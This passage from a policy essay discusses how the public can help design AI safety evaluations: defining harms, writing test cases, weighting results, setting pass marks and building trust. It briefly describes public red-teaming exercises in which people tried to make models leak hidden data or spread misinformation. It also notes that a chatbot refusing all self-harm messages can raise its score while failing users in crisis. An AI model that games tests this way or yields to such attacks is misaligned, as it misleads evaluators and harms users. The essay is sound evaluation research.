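Weights and pass marks are not on the list, although they depend on people's values at least as much as anything that is.

### Choosing the harms

Members of the public know about harms they have experienced, including some that developers haven't thought to look for. They can say much less about harms that nobody has experienced yet, and they may not know whether a test could detect a particular harm, so specialists need to address both.

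The largest attempt to ask the public is Global Dialogues, a series of online discussions run by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit that wants the public to have more say over AI. According to *Democracy and AI*, CIP's review of its work in 2025, more than 10,000 people in over 70 countries took part in six rounds that year. CIP samples different groups separately so that none is left out, and participants consider trade-offs before they answer. In one result, 13.7% said that someone they knew had had a deeply concerning or reality-distorting interaction with AI, which is a good reason to test how chatbots respond to delusions. CIP says that Meta, Cohere and the British and American government institutes used the findings, partly to shape what they evaluate, but it doesn't name a test that any of them added.

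Even a large general sample is a poor way to find rare harms. If a harm affects one person in 2,000, a sample of 10,000 will include about five of its victims. Asking organisations that already work with the people affected is more efficient.

Samiksha, an Indian project by CIP, Microsoft Research India and Karya, which pays low-income people for digital work, began with interviews with representatives of five health organisations, four of which had already deployed chatbots. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes this pilot on health chatbots, which ran from June to August 2025. The researchers grouped what they heard into eight topics. They kept reproductive health as a topic, despite its sensitivity, because the organisations said that women may find it easier to ask a chatbot about it than to ask a relative. The organisations were unpaid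 and had time for only a few hours of interviews, so other people had to write the test.

Projects like this mostly produce tests of how a model performs in a particular culture or field. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals* calls these contextual evaluations and distinguishes them from tests of raw ability and misuse. The public has had much less influence on the tests for weapons and cyberattacks that most concern regulators of frontier AI.

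### Defining a harm

The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* gives an example of why definitions matter. A woman tells a chatbot, in a mixture of Hindi and English, that her husband sometimes hits her. She asks how to stay safe without sending him to jail. The chatbot replies in English, cites the domestic violence law and tells her to complain to an official or a magistrate. This answer would probably pass a test of legal accuracy, but a helpline counsellor would fail it because it ignores what she said about jail and doesn't mention the confidential helpline she could call at any hour. Lawyers are still needed to check any alternative, such as telling her that a court can order her husband not to hurt her without imprisoning him.

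A bad definition can also hide a harm in official statistics. In HRDAG's *The Data are Clear* (2025), Price describes how hundreds of volunteers read complaints against the Chicago police that a judge had ordered released. The police department had labelled some incidents as routine matters, such as improper searches, but the volunteers classed them as sexual assault. Data scientists then trained a model on the volunteers' categories and used it to sort the much larger collection of complaints.

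Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, give an unusually detailed account of how to get from a vague concept to a definition. They wanted to measure whether AI-generated images depict culturally important objects appropriately. They recruited 10 blind or partially sighted people in the UK, 9 people from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and 8 from Kerala, and paid them £75 or 500 rupees. The process had five steps:

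1. Researchers who belonged to these communities chose two objects for each, such as a guide cane and a braille notetaker.
2. In hour-long online workshops, participants considered 10 or 16 images of each object and said whether each could represent it to the public, and why. Blind participants heard descriptions of the images.
3. Participants listed the most important criteria.
4. The researchers turned these into yes-or-no questions. They left out criteria that participants thought minor or strongly disagreed about.
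5. An image counted as appropriate only if it met every remaining criterion.

The guide cane ended up with seven criteria, including that it must have white sections and a tip at the bottom, and must not look like a wooden walking stick. The researchers also asked GPT-4o to write criteria, and it required a braille notetaker to have a display for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person. Participants also made choices that technical knowledge could not settle. Real notetakers may have either an ordinary keyboard or a braille one, but participants wanted images to show the braille one because it reflects their culture and the technology they campaign for.

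Johnson and colleagues classify their method as consultation, the fourth rung on Arnstein's ladder. The researchers chose the objects and decided which disagreements were serious enough to remove a criterion.

Medical researchers have a similar problem with "estimands", the quantities that trials aim to estimate. A trial can estimate a drug's effect on everyone who was prescribed it or only on those who kept taking it, and the results may differ greatly if the side effects are unpleasant. *Starting a conversation about estimands with public partners involved in clinical trials* reports that the public partners unanimously wanted a part in this choice, provided someone explained the term. Designers of a chatbot test face the same choice when users leave after a refusal. If they count only completed conversations, they may miss the people whom the refusal hurt most.

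### Writing the cases

In the Samiksha pilot, 15 paid workers wrote 810 health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. One person with diabetes didn't feel like taking medication and asked how else to control the disease. Another asked whether wearing jeans at night makes women less likely to have children, as a friend had claimed. Medical exam questions rarely mention a patient's friend or mother-in-law, or why the patient doesn't want to take medication.

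The workers needed training and feedback to avoid textbook questions, and the examples they received influenced what they wrote: several wrote about rat bites after seeing a question about snakebites. Their questions also tended to be less urgent than those people ask in practice. The researchers suggest adding questions from chatbot records and online forums. In a separate task, workers had adapted 260 questions from a real chatbot's records, but the researchers left these out of the evaluation, partly because many depended on the rest of the conversation. The workers were aged 19 to 36, and all used chatbots regularly. They knew the languages and customs well, but an older villager who has never used a chatbot might ask different questions.

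Samiksha has since grown to more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages, according to CIP, which planned to launch it at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Karya's *End of The Year 2025* gives the total as over 20,000. Other researchers have reused the method. *UPDESH* (2025) collected 4,399 questions this way and used them in 91,982 head-to-head comparisons between versions of language models. Karya has also worked with 20,000 low-income women to produce more than 15,000 sentences about gender, which it plans to turn into a test for bias in six Indian languages.

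CIP's Weval platform is meant to let people who can't program write their own tests. They supply prompts and criteria for a good answer, and the platform applies them to different models. Before Sri Lanka's local elections in 2025, civil society groups used it to ask models practical questions about voting, and most gave generic answers of little help. For a test on maternal and reproductive health in India, 20 medical professionals reviewed the questions. CIP also worked with mental health professionals on a test covering suicidality, child safety and psychotic symptoms. A badly written test case in these areas could reward a dangerous answer, so clinical review is essential.

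**Public red teaming.** Developers of tests can also collect cases by inviting people to break the model. At the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas in August 2023, 2,244 people attacked eight language models in 50-minute sessions. They produced more than 17,000 conversations on 21 set challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or produce misinformation. In late 2024, Singapore's government ran an exercise in which more than 350 people from nine Asian countries tested four models for cultural bias, in English and in their own languages. They could recognise stereotypes that an American tester would probably miss. NIST supported another exercise in autumn 2024, with an online round open to American residents and a final at a security conference in Virginia.

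Red teaming finds failures but can't show how common they are, because the number found depends on how many people try, how skilled they are and what the organisers ask them to do. Specialists have to turn each successful attempt into a set of similar cases and run them repeatedly, which often doesn't happen. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) notes that findings from public workshops and deliberations tend to end up in written reports instead of tests that can be rerun on the next version. It proposes borrowing a practice from software engineering, where programmers who fix a fault add a test to catch it if it returns. Each public concern would be linked to a numbered test, so people could check whether an update had brought the problem back.

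A community that publishes its test also risks contamination, meaning that models may be trained on the questions. CIP wants developers to optimise their models directly for a planned set of tests on truthfulness and impartiality, so it would need to keep some questions private.

### Judging the answers

In the Samiksha pilot, 23 native speakers rated answers from three models for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, and recorded a voice note to explain each rating. They also chose the better of two answers. The speakers were confident about clarity and relevance but found accuracy hard to judge, even though the researchers asked only for a general impression.

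This suggests that a doctor should judge whether the advice is correct and safe, and a patient should judge whether they could understand it and act on it. An answer is bad if it fails on either count. In the larger version of Samiksha, experts and civil society partners also reviewed a sample of the community's ratings. CIP says the experts' views matched the ratings, but gives no figures.

The researchers chose not to write model answers because doing so would have taken a lot of doctors' time and many of the questions had no single right answer. But this left raters with nothing to check a confident but false answer against.

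Human ratings are slow and expensive, so evaluators increasingly use AI models as judges. In the pilot, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, an Indian model, gave almost every answer high marks, while people were stricter and disagreed more with one another. The correlation between the AI judges' scores and the human scores was about 0.13 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none), compared with 0.40 between the two AI judges. People preferred the answers of Qwen3, a Chinese model, but GPT-4o preferred those of Sarvam-M.

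Johnson and colleagues found better agreement on images. GPT-4o reached the same verdict as a human researcher on 78% to 88% of the images of each object. It was 98% accurate at judging whether a cane was white but only 39% accurate at judging whether braille was valid, and the braille's validity mattered a great deal to blind participants. The human researcher rejected all 50 images of a Keralan racing boat, but GPT-4o accepted 17%.

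GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones would probably do better. Evaluators should still compare any AI judge with people on each criterion, because a judge can agree closely with people overall but fail on the criteria that were hardest to get without the community.

### Weighting the results

Suppose an evaluator tests two models for three harms: help with hacking, bad replies to people in crisis, and worse service for people who write in dialect. A model's score for each harm is the share of cases it handled well. Suppose also that experts give the harms weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and a public panel gives them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

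| | Hacking | Crisis | Dialect | Expert weights | Public weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Model B | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

With the experts' weights, Model A scores 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.80, and Model B scores 0.74. With the public's weights, Model A scores 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.69, and Model B scores 0.79. So the two groups would choose different models, even though they agree on every test result.

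Equal weights put Model B ahead, even though they may look neutral. Averaging the two sets of weights also puts it ahead, by 0.765 to 0.745. An evaluator who publishes only a total has therefore made a decision about values, perhaps without noticing. Publishing the three scores and the weights lets anyone who disagrees recalculate the total.

Some of the gap between the experts and the panel may come from different information. The experts may know that one successful attack can shut down a hospital, while the panel may know how many people turn to a chatbot late at night. Each group should hear what the other knows before it chooses. Any remaining disagreement is about values, on which the experts have no special authority.

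The wording of the question matters too. People who rate each harm's importance out of ten don't know what they are trading. A clearer question would present the actual choice between Model A and Model B by asking whether people would accept 20 more failures per 100 hacking requests in return for 25 fewer per 100 conversations with people in crisis and 5 fewer per 100 messages in dialect.

Nesta, a British innovation foundation, has asked a simpler question of this kind about AI in public services. It found that 46% of people thought public support should matter more in judging a tool, and 18% thought cost savings should. The answers varied with people's politics, which a single set of "public weights" would hide. Think Digital Partners' *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (2025) reports that Labour voters were the most likely to put public support first, at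 56%, while 28% of Conservative voters preferred cost savings.

### Handling disagreement

Participants in the image workshops disagreed about a third of the images. Evaluators can average the answers, report each group's answers separately, or ask participants to discuss their disagreements.

Averaging takes little effort and gives one number, but a majority can outweigh the people most affected. If 72 of 80 raters in a majority group accept an answer but only 4 of 20 in a minority group do, the average acceptance rate is 76%. The answer would pass a 70% threshold even though most of the minority rejected it.

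Some projects adjust the average to reward agreement across groups. If left-wing and right-wing participants are equal in number, a statement supported by 58% of each group would then rank above one supported by 90% of the left and 30% of the right, even though the second is more popular overall. CIP uses a similar method in Global Dialogues. This approach helps find common ground, but it may hide a harm that only one group suffers.

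Separate scores for each group would reveal the minority's objection. For PRISM, a 2024 dataset, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models and rated their answers. The dataset records who gave each rating, and the ranking of the models depended on whose ratings were counted. But separate scores need many more raters. With 20 people in a group, the margin of error can be about 22 percentage points either way. Someone also has to decide which groups to report, and one person can belong to several, as a blind woman from Kerala does. If the groups still disagree, separate scores describe the disagreement but don't settle what the test should reward.

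In deliberation, people hear one another's reasons and may change their minds. STELA, another project from 2024, held discussions with four underrepresented groups in the United States about how chatbots should behave. Hamna and colleagues describe it as a way to get rules for chatbots from the communities themselves. CIP brought together about 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives to help create a test of political bias. They produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria, and CIP reports more than 70% agreement across political groups on what counts as bias. This is impressive on such a divisive subject, but a large minority may still disagree. People who agree that a chatbot should be neutral may also disagree about whether a particular answer about abortion is neutral.

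Deliberation takes time, so the groups are usually small. Confident speakers can sway the others, and people may give in without being convinced. Polls miss things too. In one project, Nesta's polls found no significant difference between social care users and the general public, but the discussions did reveal differences. A poll of a small panel can detect only large gaps, and it can't pick up concerns left out of the questionnaire.

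Researchers can also avoid a disagreement by leaving it out of the test. Participants in the image workshops disagreed about whether a guide cane could have red reflective tape, so Johnson and colleagues dropped the criterion. They acknowledge that this may favour dominant views. In Samiksha, one health organisation wanted answers to be reassuring, even if slightly optimistic, while another wanted complete facts with references. The researchers chose criteria broad enough for both, such as "helpfulness". This avoided a split between the organisations, but each rater had to decide individually whether reassurance or completeness was more helpful.

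For a safety test, it is probably best to report both the average score and the score from each group with a particular stake, and to use deliberation to find out why the scores differ. For example, a model shouldn't pass a test of its replies to people in crisis just because people who have never been in a crisis liked the replies.

### Setting the pass mark

A pass mark can matter more than the weights. If a model must score at least 0.65 on every harm, Model A fails whatever the weights, because it scores 0.60 on crisis conversations. If the minimum for hacking is 0.75, Model B fails instead.

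Affected people can say which failures they would tolerate, given their alternatives. Someone facing a six-month waiting list may accept a chatbot that gives poor advice 5% of the time, while someone who can call a good helpline may not. Specialists then have to turn that judgement into a test with enough cases to apply it reliably. For example, if a panel will accept no more than 5 failures in 100 and the evaluator runs only 100 cases, a model with a true failure rate of 7% has about a 29% chance of passing.

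The rule for combining criteria also affects how hard a test is to pass, sometimes unintentionally. Johnson and colleagues required images to meet every criterion. If an image generator met each of the seven criteria for a guide cane 90% of the time, and its mistakes were unrelated, only 48% of its images would pass. This may be right if every criterion is essential, as a cane's tip is, but it would be harsh if some were only preferences.

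Nesta asks panels of the public whether a government AI tool is acceptable, which is close to asking them to set a pass mark. It first tried the approach on tools for humanitarian agencies. In November 2024, people affected by the earthquake in Antakya, Turkey, assessed software that estimates building damage, and most supported its use after discussing the risks (Nesta's *Successfully embedding AI in public services will require public oversight*).

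In 2025 Nesta ran 36 workshops with 281 people on two British tools, according to its *Public AI assurance*. Participants learned about a tool, discussed it in small groups and answered polls, and Nesta summarised the results in an "AI Social Readiness Advisory Label". The first tool was Consult, which the government built to analyse responses to its public consultations. Nesta held 18 workshops on it in May and June with 144 people, half of them online and half in Manchester, Newcastle and London. The second was Magic Notes, which writes up social workers' meetings.

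Nesta's *AI Social Readiness* reports that 60% of participants were positive about Consult and that its developer accepted all their recommendations. For Magic Notes, 74% thought the benefits outweighed the risks. But Nesta's label is advisory, and it is hard to say whether 60% is a pass without a defined threshold. An agency that wants public opinion to affect its decision should say beforehand how much support it needs, which would also bring it closer to Matias and Price's equipoise. More than 100 councils had already piloted Magic Notes by the time Nesta consulted the public, and some participants asked why they hadn't been included earlier.

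The conditions the panels set were more useful than the percentages. Nesta found that people wanted more human checking when Consult handled sensitive or local issues. This amounts to setting different pass marks for different uses. An agency could test Consult against them by measuring how often it misses an important point in each kind of consultation.

### Interpreting the outcome

If a chatbot starts refusing every message about self-harm, its score for avoiding dangerous advice will improve, but people who have been in crisis could say that the chatbot has become worse. Specialists would have to check whether the change in score was larger than chance would explain and whether the developer had altered anything else.

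Affected people may also know how the data was produced. HRDAG and the American Civil Liberties Union involved the public when they re-examined a tool that child welfare officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use to screen reports of neglect. They found that the tool unfairly classed certain families as high risk. The county has much more data on families who rely on public services than on those who pay for private therapy or drug treatment. A parent who has been through the system may see that a long record can reflect poverty rather than danger to a child.

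Matias's own research shows how users can help explain an algorithm's behaviour. Moderators of a large news forum on Reddit wanted readers to fact-check unreliable stories, but the extra comments might have led Reddit's algorithm to promote those stories. Matias and the moderators ran an experiment and found that the algorithm ranked the stories lower on average when readers were encouraged to check them. Someone testing the algorithm in a laboratory, without the readers, couldn't have found this.

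*A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) proposes pairing every overall score with at least one evaluation in which affected people decide what counts as evidence and what the results mean. Such an evaluation might study a few very different individuals in depth. The paper also recommends that evaluators build tools that let people change a speaker's voice and see how the system responds. A person with a stammer could then find out whether a speech recogniser works for them, which an average error rate can't show. These methods are also harder for developers to optimise for than a single number. But a regulator that has to compare ten systems or defend a ban in court will still need numbers, so these methods can supplement a scored test but not replace it.

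## Effects of public involvement on test quality and trust

Public involvement could make an AI evaluation more accurate or relevant, and it could make people more willing to believe the result. The two effects need separate evidence, because people can trust a bad test and ignore a good one. Amtivo, a certification firm, showed British people ten real trust marks and three it had invented, including one for a fictitious "UK Plumbing Assessment Scheme", and reports that one in three were fooled by the fakes. Amtivo sells certification and benefits from concern about fake marks, but the example is still useful because the invented marks were not based on any testing. A classified test of a model's hacking abilities, by contrast, may be excellent, but the public can't judge its quality.

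More trust isn't always an improvement. Suppose half of all evaluations are sound, and people believe 60% of the sound ones and 60% of the unsound ones. If public meetings raise both figures to 80%, people trust evaluations more but are no better at recognising a bad one. If evaluators publish their methods instead, people might believe 80% of the sound evaluations and 30% of the unsound ones. Average trust would fall from 60% to 55%, but people would be much better at telling sound evaluations from unsound ones.

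### Evidence on test quality

Participants have improved measurements in some cases. Volunteers who reclassified complaints against the Chicago police improved on the department's own labels, and blind participants produced better criteria for a braille notetaker than GPT-4o did. But neither example compared participants with a team of specialists trying to write the best test they could.

The best-known case of outsiders exposing a flaw in commercial AI is Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 study of systems that classify faces by gender. According to *Auditing of AI* (2024), they found that the systems were significantly more accurate for lighter-skinned men than for darker-skinned women. But both were expert researchers, so the case is better evidence for independent testing than for involving the general public.

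In *Beyond Bias Detection*, members of the public who audited government algorithms applied consistent ideas of fairness and adjusted them to the context, but they didn't always prioritise the biases they recognised. An evaluator who asks only for participants' top concerns could therefore miss other harms the participants noticed. It would be safer to ask them first what problems they noticed, and then which matter most.

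Researchers could test directly, and fairly simply, whether public participation improves evaluations. Two teams of specialists could write evaluations of the same chatbot, one with help from affected people and one without. After the chatbot's release, researchers could check which evaluation better predicted users' complaints and injuries. No one seems to have published such a comparison for any AI system, so the claim that participation improves tests rests on case studies, and organisers are more likely to publish the successful ones.

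The British project Public Voices in AI has reviewed research on what people think about AI. Oman, who leads the review, argues in *Assuring Inclusive AI* (2025) that the usual review methods leave out much of the relevant evidence. Systematic reviews typically favour representative samples and randomised trials, and discard small participatory studies in minor journals, which are often the ones that involve marginalised people. Oman would include every study that asks people about AI, then look at who is missing or misrepresented.

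This is a good way to find harms, since a single credible report can justify a new test case, but it doesn't give a good estimate of how often participation helps, because the small studies lack comparison groups and adding more of them doesn't fix that. Oman also previews a survey suggesting that most AI researchers want AI to reflect human values but don't read or consult social science research on what those values are. Better evidence about the public may therefore not reach the people who write the tests.

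### Whom people trust to test AI

Surveys consistently find support for outside testing. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* describes a Gallup survey in which 72% of American adults said independent experts should test AI systems for safety before release. In Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?*, 89% of respondents in June 2026 supported compulsory third-party review of the most powerful systems.

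The agreement largely disappears when people have to choose one institution. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey by the research organisation RAND in which "none of the above" was the most common answer. Just Capital, a nonprofit that surveys the public about corporate behaviour, also found no consensus.

| Survey | People asked | Question | Answers |
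|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Representative sample of US adults, 2025 | Who should conduct safety tests before release (more than one answer possible) | Independent experts 72%, government 48%, each company 37% |
| Verasight | 1,690 US adults, June 2026 | "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" | US government 30%, Anthropic 14% |
| Sargent and colleagues | 2,000 US adults, March–April 2025 | "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" | "None of the above" first, then mostly partnerships |
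| Just Capital | Members of the public | Who should monitor AI safety (one answer) | Federal agency like the FDA 23%, not sure 20%, industry coalition 18% |

Question wording explains some of the differences. Verasight asked about the government and Anthropic during their public dispute over a model, and more than half of respondents chose neither. RAND asked about running advanced AI, which is a bigger job than testing it. Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some respondents who chose it may have distrusted every option.

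Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) gives the wording of the item that 89% of respondents supported. The item refers to "independent, third-party evaluators" but doesn't mention that the developer might choose and pay them. Support for the item therefore can't be read as support for the arrangements that companies have made so far.

Trust in government testing also depends on who is in government. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats are now more doubtful than Republicans that the US government can regulate AI effectively. In Britain, 89% of people want an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, but 84% fear that the government will put partnerships with technology companies ahead of the public interest, according to TechRound's account of Ada Lovelace Institute polling. Stanford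 HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that people in Southeast Asia trust their own governments to regulate AI much more than North Americans and Europeans do.

Groups that campaign for stricter AI regulation get survey results similar to those of pollsters with less at stake. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), Americans ranked scientific organisations and government regulators above AI companies as the bodies that should decide how advanced AI develops. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that majorities in both parties supported mandatory safety standards.

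None of these questions asks whether people would trust a test more if the public had helped to design it.

### Experiments on audits and trust

Experiments can test whether an audit changes what people believe, but most study labels. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (2023), which drew on 12 interviews and a survey of 302 people, suggested that labels can communicate that an AI system is trustworthy. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally had no effect on trust in an AI system, except among people who trusted the issuing institution. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) describes the wider evidence as mixed.

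Wischnewski and colleagues' exception fits an older argument in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) that auditing can add to trust only if people trust the auditors and failing an audit has meaningful consequences. A new auditor with no reputation may therefore do excellent work for years before the public notices.

A later experiment, summarised in OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, had 644 people use an AI tool that looked for bacterial infestations. A certificate raised their trust in the tool by about 11% before they used it and made them slightly less vigilant. After they had used it, their trust depended most on its reliability, and a certified tool that performed badly disappointed them more than an uncertified one that did the same. But people can't correct their trust this way if the danger is a rare catastrophe, because nearly every user will have a good experience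 until it happens.

Research on election audits gives a better idea of which features affect trust. Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues (2023) surveyed 2,000 Americans for *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?* Telling people that an audit had confirmed a result didn't make them more confident in it. When people compared audits with different features, posting the results publicly raised confidence the most and withholding them lowered it the most. Confidence was also higher when an outside contractor ran the audit than when election officials did. The number of miscounted ballots, from 0 to 100, had no consistent effect.

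If AI audits work similarly, companies that keep reports confidential lose much of the benefit. But Jaffe and colleagues also found that Republicans and independents preferred outside contractors while Democrats trusted them less, probably because of partisan reviews of the 2020 election in Arizona and Wisconsin. An AI evaluator could likewise lose the trust of one party's supporters if the other party adopts it.

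The closest study of civilian oversight is less encouraging. In *Does civilian oversight impact police legitimacy?*, Schiff, Schiff and colleagues (2025) gave 2,503 American adults an account of alleged police misconduct. Some read only the police chief's conclusion, and others also read a civilian review board's. On average, the board's involvement didn't make people think the investigation was fairer, although it reassured people who strongly disliked the police. Trust in the chief didn't rise significantly when the board agreed with the chief, but it fell by about a third of a standard deviation when the board disagreed. Disagreement also lowered trust in the board.

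If a police chief has cleared a guilty officer, people ought to trust the chief less, and a developer may likewise deserve the harm that outside evaluators do to its reputation. The fall in trust in the board is more worrying, because it suggests that an evaluator may lose public trust even when it exposes a real fault. Publishing the evidence might help, since people could then judge who was right, but Schiff and colleagues' experiment didn't test this.

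Only one of these experiments involved anything like public participation in a decision. Fulay, Mohanty and Ravi (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, had people explore a visualisation of other participants' experiences and beliefs. All 181 participants faced decisions that went against their preferences, but those who used the visualisation found the process more legitimate and trusted it more. This is promising for disputes over what a test should reward, but the study was small and examined how people accept decisions. The same visualisation could also help persuade people to accept a bad decision.

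### Participation inside AI companies

Companies may not use public participation even if it improves tests. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed nine people who worked at AI companies and three outside specialists between September 2022 and January 2023 for *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023). The interviewees mostly approved of public participation but could describe few examples. They most often mentioned consulting people outside the company, usually experts.

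Interviewees described several obstacles to public participation. It took time and money, and few staff had the skills for it. Nobody was clearly responsible for it, so it depended on individuals whose employers didn't reward the work. Companies had little reason to publish what they learned, and some feared giving away intellectual property. General-purpose models made participation harder because participants couldn't tell how a model would affect them. One company held a broad public discussion of AI's benefits and harms and found it too unfocused to be useful. Another interviewee recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants.

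Twelve interviews are too few to show how common these problems were, and three interviewees didn't allow the researchers to quote them. But most interviewees were already interested in participation, so if they knew of few examples, their colleagues probably knew of fewer.

Companies now ask far more people for their views on AI. Futurum Group's *Americans Want AI to Cure Cancer* describes Anthropic's 2026 survey of nearly 52,000 Americans. Only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI. A survey of this size addresses the problem of cost, but Groves and colleagues class surveys as "non participation" because respondents have no power over what happens next. Anthropic could learn that people fear losing their jobs or becoming mentally dependent on AI without having to test for either.

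### Consultation that changes nothing

Groves and colleagues discuss this problem, which Sloane and colleagues call "participation-washing". A company or government invites people to speak, ignores them, and cites their involvement as evidence that it acted responsibly. One of Groves and colleagues' interviewees described a version in which a company talks to some Black people, reports that they were fine with the product, and calls itself fair. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares government consultations on AI in the United States, Colombia and Australia, and concludes that policymakers aren't really listening to citizens' concerns.

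This is a strong objection to how organisations often consult people, but it would justify abandoning participation only if nothing could hold the organisation to the result. A developer could announce before a consultation which decisions are open, and publish afterwards which tests it added, changed or refused to change, with reasons. If it isn't prepared to change anything, it shouldn't hold the consultation, because it would waste participants' time and the public might mistake it for scrutiny.

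### Who takes part

Volunteers usually differ from the rest of the public, and surveys suggest this would affect their advice. In Just Capital's survey, 29% of daily AI users wanted an industry coalition to monitor safety, compared with 18% of all respondents. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries and found that people with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others. A panel of well-educated AI enthusiasts could therefore set a more lenient pass mark than the public would.

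How much it matters that volunteers are representative depends on the task. If one volunteer shows that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in Tamil, the fault is real however unusual the volunteer is. But when volunteers decide what failure rate is acceptable, any unusual views they hold shape a standard that applies to everyone. Evaluators can use open calls to find harms, but they need a random or carefully balanced sample to set weights and limits. They may also need to recruit extra people from small groups that a random sample would miss.

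Another problem with open comment processes is that companies can pay people to respond. *Lost in Translation* notes that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, advises officials to "ensure that vocal vested interests do not dominate the process". Oman points out that the US government invited "interested parties", not the general public, to give input on its AI Action Plan.

Officials can reduce this imbalance by judging comments on their evidence instead of counting them, asking commenters to disclose who paid them, and funding groups that can't afford specialists. However, developers had extra influence over the EU's Code of Practice mainly because they could refuse to sign it. Giving consumer groups more seats wouldn't have removed that threat, but a binding law would have.

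### Tests the public can't see

People can say what a test is for without seeing its questions. This matters for tests about making biological weapons, because evaluators can't publish the questions and even asking a panel to discuss them could be dangerous. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people read short, balanced summaries of AI's risks and benefits in workplaces, policing and warfare, then chose between hypothetical sets of rules. They were 12 percentage points more likely to choose rules that put safety first than rules that put innovation first, and this preference was similar in all three areas. Their preference for government over company control was about a quarter as large.

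People can express fairly consistent priorities about dangerous technology without knowing the technical details. But choosing between "safety" and "innovation" is much easier than setting a limit. Survey respondents also didn't have to accept a specific drawback, such as a medical tool arriving a year later. A panel would need more information and time than a survey allows.

For a biological weapons test, a panel could decide how much extra help a model may give a novice, how certain the evaluators must be, and whether the developer may release the model while fixing a fault. Specialists with security clearance would write the questions. They could explain the scoring to the panel using a harmless equivalent, such as a test of whether a model can help a beginner grow ordinary yeast. The evaluators could then publish the limit and the result but not the questions.

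The panel still couldn't check whether the secret test followed its instructions. A second specialist, whom neither the developer nor the evaluator had chosen, could compare the test with the instructions and publish a conclusion. The public would have to trust that specialist, and Wischnewski and colleagues' results suggest that the conclusion would reassure only people who already trusted them. This arrangement is weaker than open scrutiny, but it gives the public more control than letting the developer or a government agency set the limit in private.

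### Delay and unpaid work

Developers replace their models every few months, so recruiting a panel for each release is unrealistic, but most questions that suit a panel don't depend on the particular model. If a panel needs three months and a developer releases a model every four months, one consultation a year would provide limits for three releases. The organisers could recall the panel after a serious incident, and specialists could test for a new danger immediately and ask the panel about it later.

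The limits would still need regular revision. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who see AI as riskier and more unpredictable put more weight on safety, and expect opinions to change as people experience AI's effects. A limit that a panel set before the Hugging Face break-in might have looked too lenient a month later.

Participation also takes work, and the people most at risk from AI often do it without pay. Sloane and colleagues warn that projects can claim to value marginalised communities while using them as unrecognised labour. The health organisations that advised the Samiksha pilot were unpaid and could spare only a few hours, so not paying participants can also make the test worse. An interviewee told Groves and colleagues that for real participation "you actually have to invest before you need something from people".

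Paying participants would add little to the cost of a frontier audit. At the £75 that blind participants received for an hour-long image workshop, 100 people could attend four sessions for £30,000. Recruitment, staff and translation would cost more, but Brundage and colleagues put even a basic audit at $300,000 or more. Participants paid directly by the developer might hesitate to criticise it, as auditors do. The kind of levy proposed for auditors could pay participants too. Even with payment, it would be wrong to ask people to relive a crisis for every new model, so evaluators should reuse earlier participants' accounts, with their consent, before asking for new ones.
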